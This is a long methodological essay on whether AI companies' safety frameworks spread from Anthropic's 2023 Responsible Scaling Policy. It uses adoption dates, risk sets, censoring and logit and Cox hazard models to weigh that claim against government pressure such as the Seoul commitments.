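# What adoption dates can show about who spread AI safety practices: event-history and policy-diffusion models

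## The question that adoption dates are asked to answer

On September 19, 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted AI systems into levels of danger, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs, and required stricter precautions at each level (Anthropic, 2023). If the precautions fell behind the models, the company would have to pause training. No company had published such a document before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of these policies. The March edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists eleven more companies that had published one: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

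People use adoption dates to judge whether the first document caused the rest. In 2023, Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which AI companies would compete to be safer. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". As evidence, it pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". The conclusion may well be true, but the dates alone don't establish it.

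A fair amount of strategy depends on the answer. If one company's voluntary step leads its rivals to follow, a cautious company has a reason to go first even when doing so hurts its business. If the rivals would have acted anyway because governments were pressing all of them, effort is better directed at governments. The same question comes up when a leading company weakens its commitments. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That worry makes sense only if other companies respond to what Anthropic does.

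Political scientists and sociologists have long studied this kind of problem, mostly in governments rather than companies. They ask why one US state passes a law soon after its neighbor, or why dozens of countries privatize their pensions within a few years of each other. Their main statistical tool is event-history analysis, a family of models of whether and when an event happens. They also have theories about how one actor's choice can affect another's. Both the models and the theories apply to AI companies, with some difficulty.

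### Three practices with dates

A *safety framework* is a published document in which a company says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards that must be in place for each before the company goes ahead. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework.

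A *system card* is a document published with an AI model or product that reports its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), for an image generator, describes the work of outside testers, how often the system produced sexual or biased images, and the filters OpenAI added in response. The practice has since become routine, and by November 2026 OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed cards or addenda even for minor model updates.

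In *red teaming*, staff or outsiders deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI described it as a way to explore what a system can do, and warned against treating it as a complete assessment of the risks. Of these practices, red teaming is the one whose start date is the hardest to establish, because outsiders usually learn of a program only when the company mentions it, which may be long after it began.

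Different practices can share a name. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) used the term for documents that help ordinary users understand the systems that rank and recommend what they see. Such documents are quite different from a report on whether a model can help with bioweapons. Recent documents also vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, which predate system cards as a format, and found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. Safety frameworks are the clearest case of the three, so most of what follows is about them.

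### Diffusion and mere succession

Researchers reserve the word *diffusion* for spread that works through influence. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, define it as a process in which choices are interdependent, meaning that what one government chooses affects what others choose. Among companies, diffusion means that one company's adoption changes the chance that another adopts. If OpenAI would have published its framework in the same month had Anthropic published nothing, the practice did not diffuse from Anthropic to OpenAI, even if the dates are consistent with influence.

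Companies can adopt a practice one after another without influencing each other. Suppose twelve companies independently decide to publish a framework, and do so at different times over a year and a half. One will be first, and an observer who sees only the dates will see a leader and eleven followers.

Braun and Gilardi call this "spurious diffusion". Their example is the spread of American legal style around the world. Kelemen and Sibbitt argued that countries adopted it because each had opened up its economy and had a fragmented political system, not because they copied America or each other. Braun and Gilardi note that such an explanation assumes the problem has something like a natural solution, since otherwise it would be odd for many actors to choose the same one independently. Publishing a document with capability thresholds isn't obviously the natural solution to any problem. That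 counts somewhat in favor of some kind of influence among the AI companies, though not necessarily influence from Anthropic.

In *Transnational diffusion*, Gilardi (2012) insists that diffusion is a process, not an outcome. Twelve companies with similar frameworks have converged, but they could have done so with or without influencing each other. He therefore treats a cluster of adoptions as only preliminary evidence of diffusion.

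Gilardi traces the worry to 1889, when the statistician Francis Galton commented on a paper comparing marriage customs across many tribes. Galton objected that some of the tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". The objection also applies to the AI case. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals (now METR) for originating the broader framework that "inspired our approach". Anthropic published first, but other companies could have taken the idea directly from ARC Evals.

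### The argument in three premises

Written out, the inference from the dates to Anthropic's influence looks like this:

1. After Anthropic published its safety framework, companies without one adopted at a higher rate than before.
2. The rate would not have risen if Anthropic had published nothing.
3. There is a route by which Anthropic's move reached the companies that adopted.

So Anthropic's move led other companies to adopt.

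If the other companies would not have adopted the practice without Anthropic, then Anthropic's move must have reached them by some route, so the premise about a route already follows from the one before it. It is still useful to state separately because a route sometimes leaves written evidence, while nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

To check whether the rate of adoption rose, a researcher needs the adoption dates and a list of the companies that could have adopted but had not. The list matters because the rate in question is what event-history analysts call the *hazard*, the chance that a company adopts in a given period if it has not adopted before. Death rates work the same way. Far more people die at 85 than at 105, even though 105 is the riskier age, because very few people live to 105. To learn how risky an age is, one has to divide the number of deaths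 at that age by the number of people who reached it.

A bare count of adopters has the same defect. Gilardi describes the S-shaped curve that researchers associate with diffusion, which climbs and then flattens when almost everyone has adopted. New adoptions can slow at that point because hardly anyone is left to adopt, even if the pressure to adopt is as strong as ever, so the slowdown doesn't by itself show that the pressure has faded.

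The safety frameworks show why the distinction matters. In May 2024, at an international meeting in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge to publish a framework of this kind, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three of the original sixteen had released detailed policies beforehand: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Taking the twenty signatories as the field and leaving out Anthropic gives a rough picture:

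| Period | Companies without a framework at the start | Published one in the period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | 19 | 2 | 11% |
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| March to December 2025 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The last row rests on the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which still counted twelve publishers. On the count alone, that plateau at twelve could pass for the top of the S-curve. The rate rules this out, because eight signatories remained and none of them published. (Two of the eight are arguable. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* index notes that IBM summarized its existing governance practices and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and counts neither as a framework for severe risks.)

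The middle row fits Anthropic's account less well. In the eight months between Anthropic's example and the Seoul pledge, two of the nineteen companies followed it, and nine more did so after the pledge. These figures are crude, because the periods differ in length and a list of companies that signed a pledge in 2024 or later is a poor guide to which companies might have adopted in 2023. Still, they show that most of the eleven companies that followed Anthropic did so after another event that could also have influenced them.

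Before the first framework appeared, the rate of adoption was zero by definition, so any later adoption raises it, whoever the first mover was. The premise that adoption rose after Anthropic's framework is therefore true, but by itself it is almost no evidence that Anthropic influenced other companies. It becomes meaningful evidence only if the rise is larger or faster than independent decisions would produce, or if it is concentrated among companies with particular reason to watch Anthropic.

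Most of the difficulty lies in establishing whether adoption would have risen anyway. The evidence has to support a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and several other factors could have driven the adoptions.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, ARC Evals (now METR) posted *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out what such a policy should contain. The group had been consulting several parties about the idea, and thought it realistic that more than one AI developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. This forecast suggests that other developers were already moving toward such policies, but two things weaken that evidence. The page names a California state senator, a British minister and Anthropic as having discussed the idea, but doesn't mention OpenAI or Google DeepMind. And because Anthropic had already published its policy, the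 forecast may have rested partly on Anthropic's example.

Governments were also pushing for these practices. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 reply to the British government, welcomed Britain's advocacy of the same practice. The Seoul pledge followed, and then laws. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. Although the California law came too late to explain a document from 2023, the expectation of regulation might explain it.

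It would help to compare companies that faced the same governments and received the same advice but differed in how much reason they had to care about Anthropic. If those with less reason adopted just as fast, Anthropic probably made little difference. Internal records would help even more. A draft framework from inside OpenAI that was well advanced before September 2023 would be stronger evidence against the premise than any statistical model could provide for it.

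The rival causes are hard to subtract because Anthropic may have influenced them. Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Signatories of the Seoul pledge likewise agreed to produce a type of document that three of them already had. If Anthropic's example helped shape the pledge, and the pledge then led nine companies to adopt frameworks, Anthropic influenced those nine indirectly. An analyst who treats Seoul purely as a competing explanation will leave that influence out of the estimate, while one who ignores Seoul will credit Anthropic with work that governments did.

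Evidence that a practice passed from one adopter to another is mostly documents and testimony. Researchers who study single cases closely look for what Gilardi calls "smoking guns", and he retells a case in which the text of a law shows its source without a regression. Venezuela copied its law on foreign tax havens from Mexico's so faithfully that the text referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Venezuela also put itself on its own blacklist, because Mexico's had included it.

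Some AI developers acknowledge their influences. Anthropic thanks ARC Evals, and a footnote in the DALL·E 3 card credits earlier model cards and system cards as inspiration. The link that matters most here is from Anthropic to the other companies. Williams and Freund state that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but they don't name the companies or show the borrowing. Frameworks could also spread without going through Anthropic, because METR's *Published company policies* page offers example drafts and support to any developer considering one. Tracing how a practice spread also helps show whether companies were learning from results, emulating a leader, competing with rivals or yielding to someone more powerful.

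Even well-documented influence may have shaped only the text of a company's framework, not whether or when the company published it. For example, a company might have promised in Seoul to publish a framework and, with the deadline approaching, read Anthropic's policy to see what one looked like. Its text would clearly show Anthropic's influence, but the company would have published a framework in the same month even if Anthropic had never written its policy.

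## What counts as an adoption, and who could have adopted

For safety frameworks, the natural event to date is a company's first publication of one. METR's lists identify the twelve publishers, but exact dates are harder to find. A dated copy of METR's list on Longterm Wiki's page *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* gives the day for Meta and Microsoft and the month for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The links in METR's March 2025 edition suggest dates for some others. Cohere's file name includes "february-2025", Amazon's ends in "final-2-9", and xAI's begins with the date February 20, 2025. The address of G42's file contains what looks like a computer timestamp for February 6, 2025. These dates could be some days off because they date the files, not their publication.

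| Company | Document | First publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 19, 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024, before the Seoul pledge |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Between May 2024 and February 3, 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Between May 2024 and February 3, 2025 |
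| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 3, 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | About February 6, 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 8, 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About February 9, 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft); August 20, 2025 (final) |
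| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 |

METR appears to list the companies in order of publication, which puts Magic and Naver after Google DeepMind and before Meta. Analysts call a date like Magic's *interval-censored* because the event happened at an unknown time between two known dates. The uncertainty matters little here, because both companies published at least about eight months after Anthropic.

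At least six of the twelve dates fall in February 2025, around the deadline that the Seoul signatories had accepted. We can learn almost nothing about influence from the order within that month. Microsoft's framework came out five days after Meta's, and it is hard to believe that Microsoft wrote it in response. Studies of this kind often use the *company-month* as their unit of data, meaning one company observed for one month while it could still adopt. Measured this way, the February adoptions are tied, which seems about right.

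Counts also go wrong when people mix first publications with later versions. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that 12 or more companies had frameworks and that the number had more than doubled in 2025. This is consistent with the table, in which at most five companies had a framework before that year. But the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a summary of the same findings, says twelve companies published their frameworks "in 2025". Taken literally, that would leave out the early adoptions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on which Anthropic's claim of influence rests. Revisions are common. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, but only version 1.0 counts as an event in a study of first adoption.

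### Drafts, summaries and borderline documents

xAI's framework shows how much can hang on a definition. METR's index counted the February 2025 document as published while it still had "Draft" in its title. If a draft doesn't count, xAI adopted six months later. Eight of the seventeen remaining signatories then published between the Seoul pledge and March 2025, instead of nine, and one of nine did so over the rest of that year, instead of none of eight.

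There are reasons to use either date. xAI wrote in the draft that its benchmarks "could be used" to measure dangerous abilities, which commits it to very little and favors the date of the final version. But the draft was xAI's public response to whatever pressure it was under, and a study of influence should use the date of that response. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that the draft had specific capability thresholds and the final version dropped them. The Future of Life Institute did find numerical thresholds in the final version, but for the risk that remains after safeguards. So under a definition that requires capability thresholds, the draft might count as an adoption while the final version might not.

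METR leaves IBM and Samsung out of its twelve, but in a footnote to its March 2025 edition it described their documents as similar ones that the companies published in response to the Seoul commitments. If the question is who responded to the pledge, both count as adopters, and the total is fourteen. IBM's summary covered practices already in use, so IBM had adopted them before it published the summary. Under a looser definition of adoption, such as having some written process for governing AI, IBM might even come before Anthropic, but outsiders can rarely tell when a company first had such a process.

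METR's list includes Cohere but not IBM, and it is not obvious why. According to METR, Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, with a focus on the risks to Cohere's business customers. Cohere explicitly set aside nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because it considered research on them immature. METR's exclusion of IBM implies that a framework has to address severe AI risks. If so, Cohere's place on the list is debatable too.

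A stricter definition of adoption could require particular contents. METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements, and in March 2025 it found capability thresholds in nine frameworks and conditions for halting model development in seven. Only five frameworks had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft.

The choice of definition affects the argument about Anthropic. On METR's full list, the share of remaining signatories that published rose from 11% before the Seoul pledge to 53% after it, about a fivefold increase. If an adoption must include both capability thresholds and a commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still qualify in the earlier period, but only Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, 24% of those remaining, qualify in the later one. The increase is then only about twofold, because many of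 the documents published after Seoul lacked the features that made Anthropic's policy distinctive.

One drawback of strict definitions is that they depend on a reader's judgment. Anyone can check a publication date, but deciding whether a document contains a "condition for halting" development takes interpretation. METR credited Nvidia with such conditions in its December 2025 edition, but had not done so in March. METR's index shows no new version of Nvidia's document in between, so METR probably changed its reading of the same text.

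### How much the documents contain

Two groups of researchers have scored what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-rating organization SaferAI, assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving lower marks for phrases like "may consider" than for firm commitments.

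Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a company that copied its rivals' best provision on every criterion would still score only 54%. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which may have helped its score.

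The three companies that published before the Seoul pledge scored a simple average of 29%, and the nine that published later averaged 16%. These scores are for later versions of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, after several rounds of revision to the September 2023 original. The early adopters had longer to improve their frameworks, so the gap doesn't show how substantial each one was when it first appeared or establish that the latecomers published for show.

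Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at a wider set of practices. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including on red teaming, public reporting and model security. Wang and colleagues broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that the companies had made public by December 31, 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, ahead of Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

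Their method shows why it is difficult to code adoptions as yes or no. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363, about three quarters. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments. A "no" means only that they found insufficient public evidence, so a company that follows a practice without disclosing it can still be scored "no". Stelling and colleagues have the same difficulty in both directions, because a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

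Whether a document that scores 8% counts as an adoption depends on the claim. If the claim is that Anthropic's example made it normal to have *a* framework, a thin one counts, because its existence is what other people notice. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people mostly discussed which companies had a plan and paid almost no attention to what the plans contained. If that is how reputations work, a company can get most of the benefit from a thin document, and an analyst who leaves such documents out will miss real influence.

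But Anthropic claimed in 2026 that others had adopted "somewhat similar standards", and a thin framework isn't good evidence of a similar standard, so the stricter definition is the right one for that claim. The sensible course is to decide on the definition before looking at the dates, run the analysis with both definitions, and be suspicious of any conclusion that holds under only one.

Keeping a promise is yet another event. In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) judged that most of the Seoul signatories, including Meta, had failed to live up to every component of their promise. Meta had published its framework two weeks earlier. So METR can list Meta as an adopter and The Midas Project can list it as having broken its promise without either group being mistaken.

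### The risk set and the companies that never adopt

The *risk set* is the group of companies that could still adopt at a given time. A company leaves it by adopting or when adoption is no longer possible, for instance because the company has closed or stopped building advanced models.

The eight Seoul signatories that had not published by December 2025 are *censored*, meaning that the study ends before they adopt, and when or whether they will is unknown. An analyst must keep them in the data. Without them, every company in the sample adopts and only the timing varies, which makes adoption look inevitable.

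Censored companies, meaning those that had not adopted a framework when observation ended, still provide information. The Future of Life Institute, with evidence up to June 3, 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had no published framework. Each therefore contributes about 24 company-months since the Seoul pledge in which it could have adopted one but did not. Stelling and colleagues, in a revision made after February 2026, name the same two companies and four others that signed the pledge but have not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute. Neither source adds to METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks.

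METR's list leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, which did not sign at Seoul and have no framework of their own. They could have published one at any time, so they belong in a risk set of advanced AI developers, and leaving them out raises the apparent rate of adoption. They did sign a Chinese set of safety commitments, as did Zhipu, and may feel that they have already met the demand. The list also omits AI45Lab, a research group in Shanghai that has published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with thresholds and mitigations, but is a laboratory rather than a company.

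### A list drawn up too late

The Seoul list has a deeper flaw as a risk set, because the first companies signed eight months after Anthropic published its framework. Treating the signatories as the companies that might have followed Anthropic in 2023 means choosing the sample with later information. Companies that were already inclined to publish a framework were surely more willing to promise one, so the list leans toward adopters and would do so even if Anthropic had influenced nobody.

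The later signatories make this worse. AGORA's September 2024 copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* has only the sixteen original names. The UK government's version (2024) shows that the government added more companies on February 7, 2025, and MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. If METR's order is right, Magic had already published its framework by then, so treating it as a signatory that later adopted would reverse the sequence.

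A better list would predate Anthropic's move, and the White House commitments supply one. Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed on September 12, a week before Anthropic published. They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Matching these names to METR's twelve publishers, and leaving out Anthropic, gives quite different pictures:

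| Risk set, without Anthropic | Companies | Published a framework by December 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories, all twenty | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| Seoul signatories, original sixteen | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| White House signatories of July 2023 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| White House signatories of July and September 2023 | 14 | 7 | 50% |

The share ranges from half to five sixths depending on the list, although the adoptions are the same. None of these lists is clearly right. The White House lists avoid information from the future, but they consist of companies that were willing to make public promises, and they miss Magic, Naver, G42 and xAI, which did publish. Wang and colleagues add that some of the White House signatories largely don't develop models. A safety framework like Anthropic's would make little sense for them, so they may never have been at risk of adopting one.

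Another approach is to pick companies by what they do, regardless of what promises they have signed, as California's Senate Bill 53 does. According to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, developers must publish a framework if they have trained, or are training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and if they and their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

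Hardly any model had used that much computing power in 2023, however, so those thresholds would leave the risk set for that year nearly empty. The revenue threshold might even exclude Anthropic, unless its large investors counted as affiliates. A researcher would have to lower the thresholds for earlier years and add each company to the risk set in the month it met them. This takes more work than copying a list of signatories, but it is the only one of these options that does not select companies for their willingness to sign.

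### System cards and red teaming

For the other two practices, even who adopted first depends on the definition. A record of them could reasonably start in 2018. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, covers work from 2018 onward because that was when most technology companies became active in the field.

| Definition of the event | Early date | Who |
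|---|---|---|
| Model card for the company's own system | 2019 | Google and OpenAI |
| Document called a "system card" | February 2022 | Meta |
| System card that reports tests for harm | April 2022 | OpenAI, for DALL·E 2 |
| Internal red team for AI | 2018 | Microsoft |
| Large public red-teaming event | August 2023 | Several companies at once |
| Standing network of outside red teamers | September 2023 | OpenAI |

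Google researchers and others had proposed model cards in 2018 as short, standard descriptions of a model's uses and limits. Whether Google, Meta or OpenAI was first to adopt documentation therefore depends on which labels count. Anthropic's adoption date also depends on whether we go by content or name. It published a long model card for Claude 2 in July 2023 but didn't use the name "system card" until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about a year and a half later.

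At least three events could count as adopting red teaming, and the first adopter depends on which one is used. Microsoft is first if the event is setting up an internal team, and OpenAI is first if it is creating a standing network of outsiders. If the event is joining a public exercise, no company is first, because Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others all submitted models to the same one at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas.

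Wang and colleagues scored companies on internal and external red teaming, but their scores show only whether public evidence existed by the end of 2024. A practice that began at some unknown earlier time is *left-censored*, and a hazard model is of little use when most cases are like this. One early report also doesn't prove that a program lasted. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, and that the work might have been an experiment it later dropped. Interviews with staff could fill some gaps, though only 9 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia. The early history of red teaming at a company like Naver or Zhipu would be especially hard to recover through interviews.

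The date of a company's first system card also depends on its release schedule, because a company can issue a card only when it has something to release. Suppose two companies decide in January to start publishing system cards. One releases a model in February and the other in October. Their first cards appear eight months apart, so the second company looks like a follower even though both decided at the same time.

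The remedy is to count releases instead of months. For each major release, the analyst records whether the company published a card with it. A company with nothing to release is temporarily outside the risk set. xAI passed up a chance to adopt when it released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out, even though it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A company that released nothing that summer had no such chance, so we can't infer its attitude to system cards from the fact that it didn't publish one.

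The same issue raised scores in Wang and colleagues' study. Fourteen of their sixteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them only because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Companies to which a practice doesn't apply can be miscounted as adopters or as refusers, depending on how the analyst codes the missing value, and they should be in neither group.

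## The hazard: the chance of adopting now, given no adoption so far

Once a researcher has a definition of adoption and a list of companies that could adopt, estimating the hazard is mostly a matter of counting. When time runs in whole months, the hazard is an ordinary probability:

h(i,t) = Pr(company i adopts in month t, given no adoption before month t)

The Seoul signatories are a first example, if we exclude Anthropic and assume, as before, that the other nineteen could all have adopted from the start. Between October 2023 and May 2024, they spent 147 company-months in the risk set and two of them published a framework, for an average hazard of 1.4% a month. Between June 2024 and March 2025, nine published in roughly 150 company-months, or about 6% a month. Unlike the shares of 11% and 53% given earlier, these rates account for the different lengths of the two periods, and the increase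 is a little over fourfold instead of fivefold.

An average over ten months hides a lot, though. In February 2025 alone, at least six of the fifteen or so remaining signatories published, a hazard of about 40%. A useful model has to let the hazard vary over time and between companies. A common choice is the logit model:

log [h(i,t) / (1 − h(i,t))] = a(t) + b × trait(i) + c × exposure(i,t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption, where the odds are the probability that the company adopts divided by the probability that it doesn't. Using log odds keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The term a(t) is the *baseline hazard* in log odds, which describes how the hazard changes over time when the measured causes stay the same. The trait is a characteristic of the company, such as the size of its safety staff. *Exposure* measures how strongly the company is subject to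 another actor's earlier move, such as by counting the direct rivals that had published a framework by the end of the previous month.

A diffusion study mainly aims to estimate c. If c is 0.7, each additional rival with a framework roughly doubles the odds that the company adopts that month, because e^0.7 is about 2. If c is zero, rivals' adoptions make no difference to those odds after accounting for the baseline and the company's traits.

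The researcher has to choose a shape for the baseline hazard, such as a separate value for every month or a smooth curve. Separate monthly values don't work well for safety frameworks, because in most months nobody adopted one, and the best estimate of the hazard for those months is exactly zero. Using a few longer periods, each with its own value, would be more practical.

### Three companies over five months

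To fit the model, the researcher treats every company-month as a separate observation, a layout that Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, explain for medical data. Here it is for three invented companies, with 1 for a month in which the company adopts and 0 for a month in which it could have adopted but didn't:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Company-months |
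|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| Company B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Company C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Earlier adopters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

Company A adopts in month 3 and then drops out of the data. Company C is censored, so it contributes five 0s and no 1. The data file has one row for each of the thirteen company-months, and each row includes the company's traits and its exposure in that month.

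The software then looks for the values of a, b and c that make the observed zeros and ones most probable. That probability, the *likelihood*, is a product over all the company-months:

L = product of h(i,t)^d(i,t) × (1 − h(i,t))^(1 − d(i,t))

Here d(i,t) is the zero or one in the table. A row with a one contributes h, the probability of adopting, and a row with a zero contributes 1 − h, the probability of not adopting. Company A therefore contributes (1 − h) × (1 − h) × h, where each h is the hazard for the corresponding month.

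Suppose the hazard depends only on whether anyone has already adopted. There was one adoption in the nine company-months when no one had yet adopted, and one in the four company-months after that. The maximum-likelihood estimates of the two hazards are therefore 1/9 and 1/4. The *hazard ratio*, which is the hazard under one condition divided by the hazard under another, is 2.25. A logit model estimates the odds ratio, which is higher, at 2.67.

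So B and C seem to have been more than twice as likely to adopt after A did. But a model with a constant hazard of 2/13 fits almost as well, since its likelihood is less than a fifth lower. Two adoptions are far too few to tell the two models apart.

*A comparison of time dependent Cox regression, pooled logistic regression* (Ngwa, Cabral and colleagues, 2016) cites the statistician Paul Allison's point that splitting subjects into more observations, such as three companies into thirteen, doesn't exaggerate the statistical significance of the results as long as each subject can have the event only once. The probability that A adopts in month 3 is the probability that it gets through months 1 and 2 without adopting, multiplied by the hazard in month 3, and the rows supply the factors in that multiplication. The extra rows don't add adoptions, and the precision of the estimates depends mostly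 on how many adoptions there are.

The layout rests on an assumption about censoring. According to Steele and Washbrook (2013), in *Discrete-time Event History Analysis*, subjects must not leave the study because they are especially likely or unlikely to have the event. Ending the study on the same day for everyone is harmless. It is more of a problem if a company leaves the risk set because it ran out of money and stopped training large models, since such a company was probably also unlikely to write a safety framework in its last months.

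Steele and Washbrook also warn about unmeasured differences between subjects. Suppose five companies have a hazard of 20% every month and another five have a hazard of 2%. The average hazard in the first month is 11%. A year later, most of the first five have adopted and left the group, and the average among the remaining companies is about 3%, although no company's own hazard has changed. The average hazard can therefore fall entirely because the companies most likely to adopt leave first. This may partly explain why no new frameworks appeared among the Seoul signatories after March 2025, since the eight that remained were probably the least inclined to publish from the start.

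### The Cox model

The main alternative to the logit is the Cox model, which describes the hazard as a baseline multiplied by the effects of the measured causes:

h(i,t) = h0(t) × exp(b × trait(i) + c × exposure(i,t))

Time is continuous here, so the hazard is a rate, not a probability. The Cox model doesn't require the researcher to choose a shape for the baseline h0(t). At each adoption date, the calculation assumes that some company adopted and considers only which one. Suppose that a large safety team doubles the hazard, and that in month 3 Company A has one while B and C do not. If one of the three adopts then, the chance that it is A is 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or one half. The baseline appears in every term of that fraction and cancels out. The software maximizes the product of these fractions over all the adoption dates. Anything else that is the same for every company on a given date also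 cancels out, including exposure to a single public move that all of them saw.

The model relies on the *proportional-hazards assumption*, which holds that the hazard ratio between two companies with given characteristics stays the same over time. If companies with large safety teams were three times as likely to adopt as other companies in late 2023, they must still be three times as likely in early 2025. This is doubtful for safety frameworks, because a large safety team might matter a great deal when publishing is a company's own idea, and much less once the company has promised a government to publish.

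Researchers can test the assumption that a trait's hazard ratio is constant by letting the trait's effect change with time and checking whether the model fits better. Steele and Washbrook did this with data on when people born in Britain in 1958 first moved in with a partner. Their Cox model estimated that women's hazard was 48% higher than men's at any age. The test showed that the difference varied with age (p = 0.011), so the 48% figure was an average of ratios that changed with age. The basic logit model makes a similar assumption about odds ratios, which researchers can relax in the same way, by letting the effect change with time.

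The choice between the two models matters most when hazards are high, because odds and probabilities then diverge. A hazard of 2% corresponds to odds of 0.0204, but a hazard of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.67. Ngwa and colleagues showed the effect by simulating 1,000 data sets of 1,000 people each, with a true coefficient of 1.0 in the Cox model. When 90% of the people eventually had the event, the Cox estimates averaged 1.002, while estimates from a logit model with a term for time averaged 1.255. When only 10% had the event, the averages were 1.003 and 1.027.

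The choice between logit and Cox models has seldom changed the conclusions of policy adoption studies. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) fitted logit models to 83 policies that had spread among US states and got very similar results with Cox models.

For AI companies, the better reason to prefer the logit is that six adoptions fell in February 2025. The Cox model works from the order of events, so with exact dates it treats Meta's five-day lead over Microsoft as informative. If the dates are recorded only by month, the six adoptions are tied and the software must use an approximation. Suresh and colleagues suggest treating time as discrete when there are many ties. A researcher who still wants hazard ratios can replace the logit with the complementary log-log, a related formula whose coefficients are directly comparable with the Cox model's.

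### How state lotteries spread

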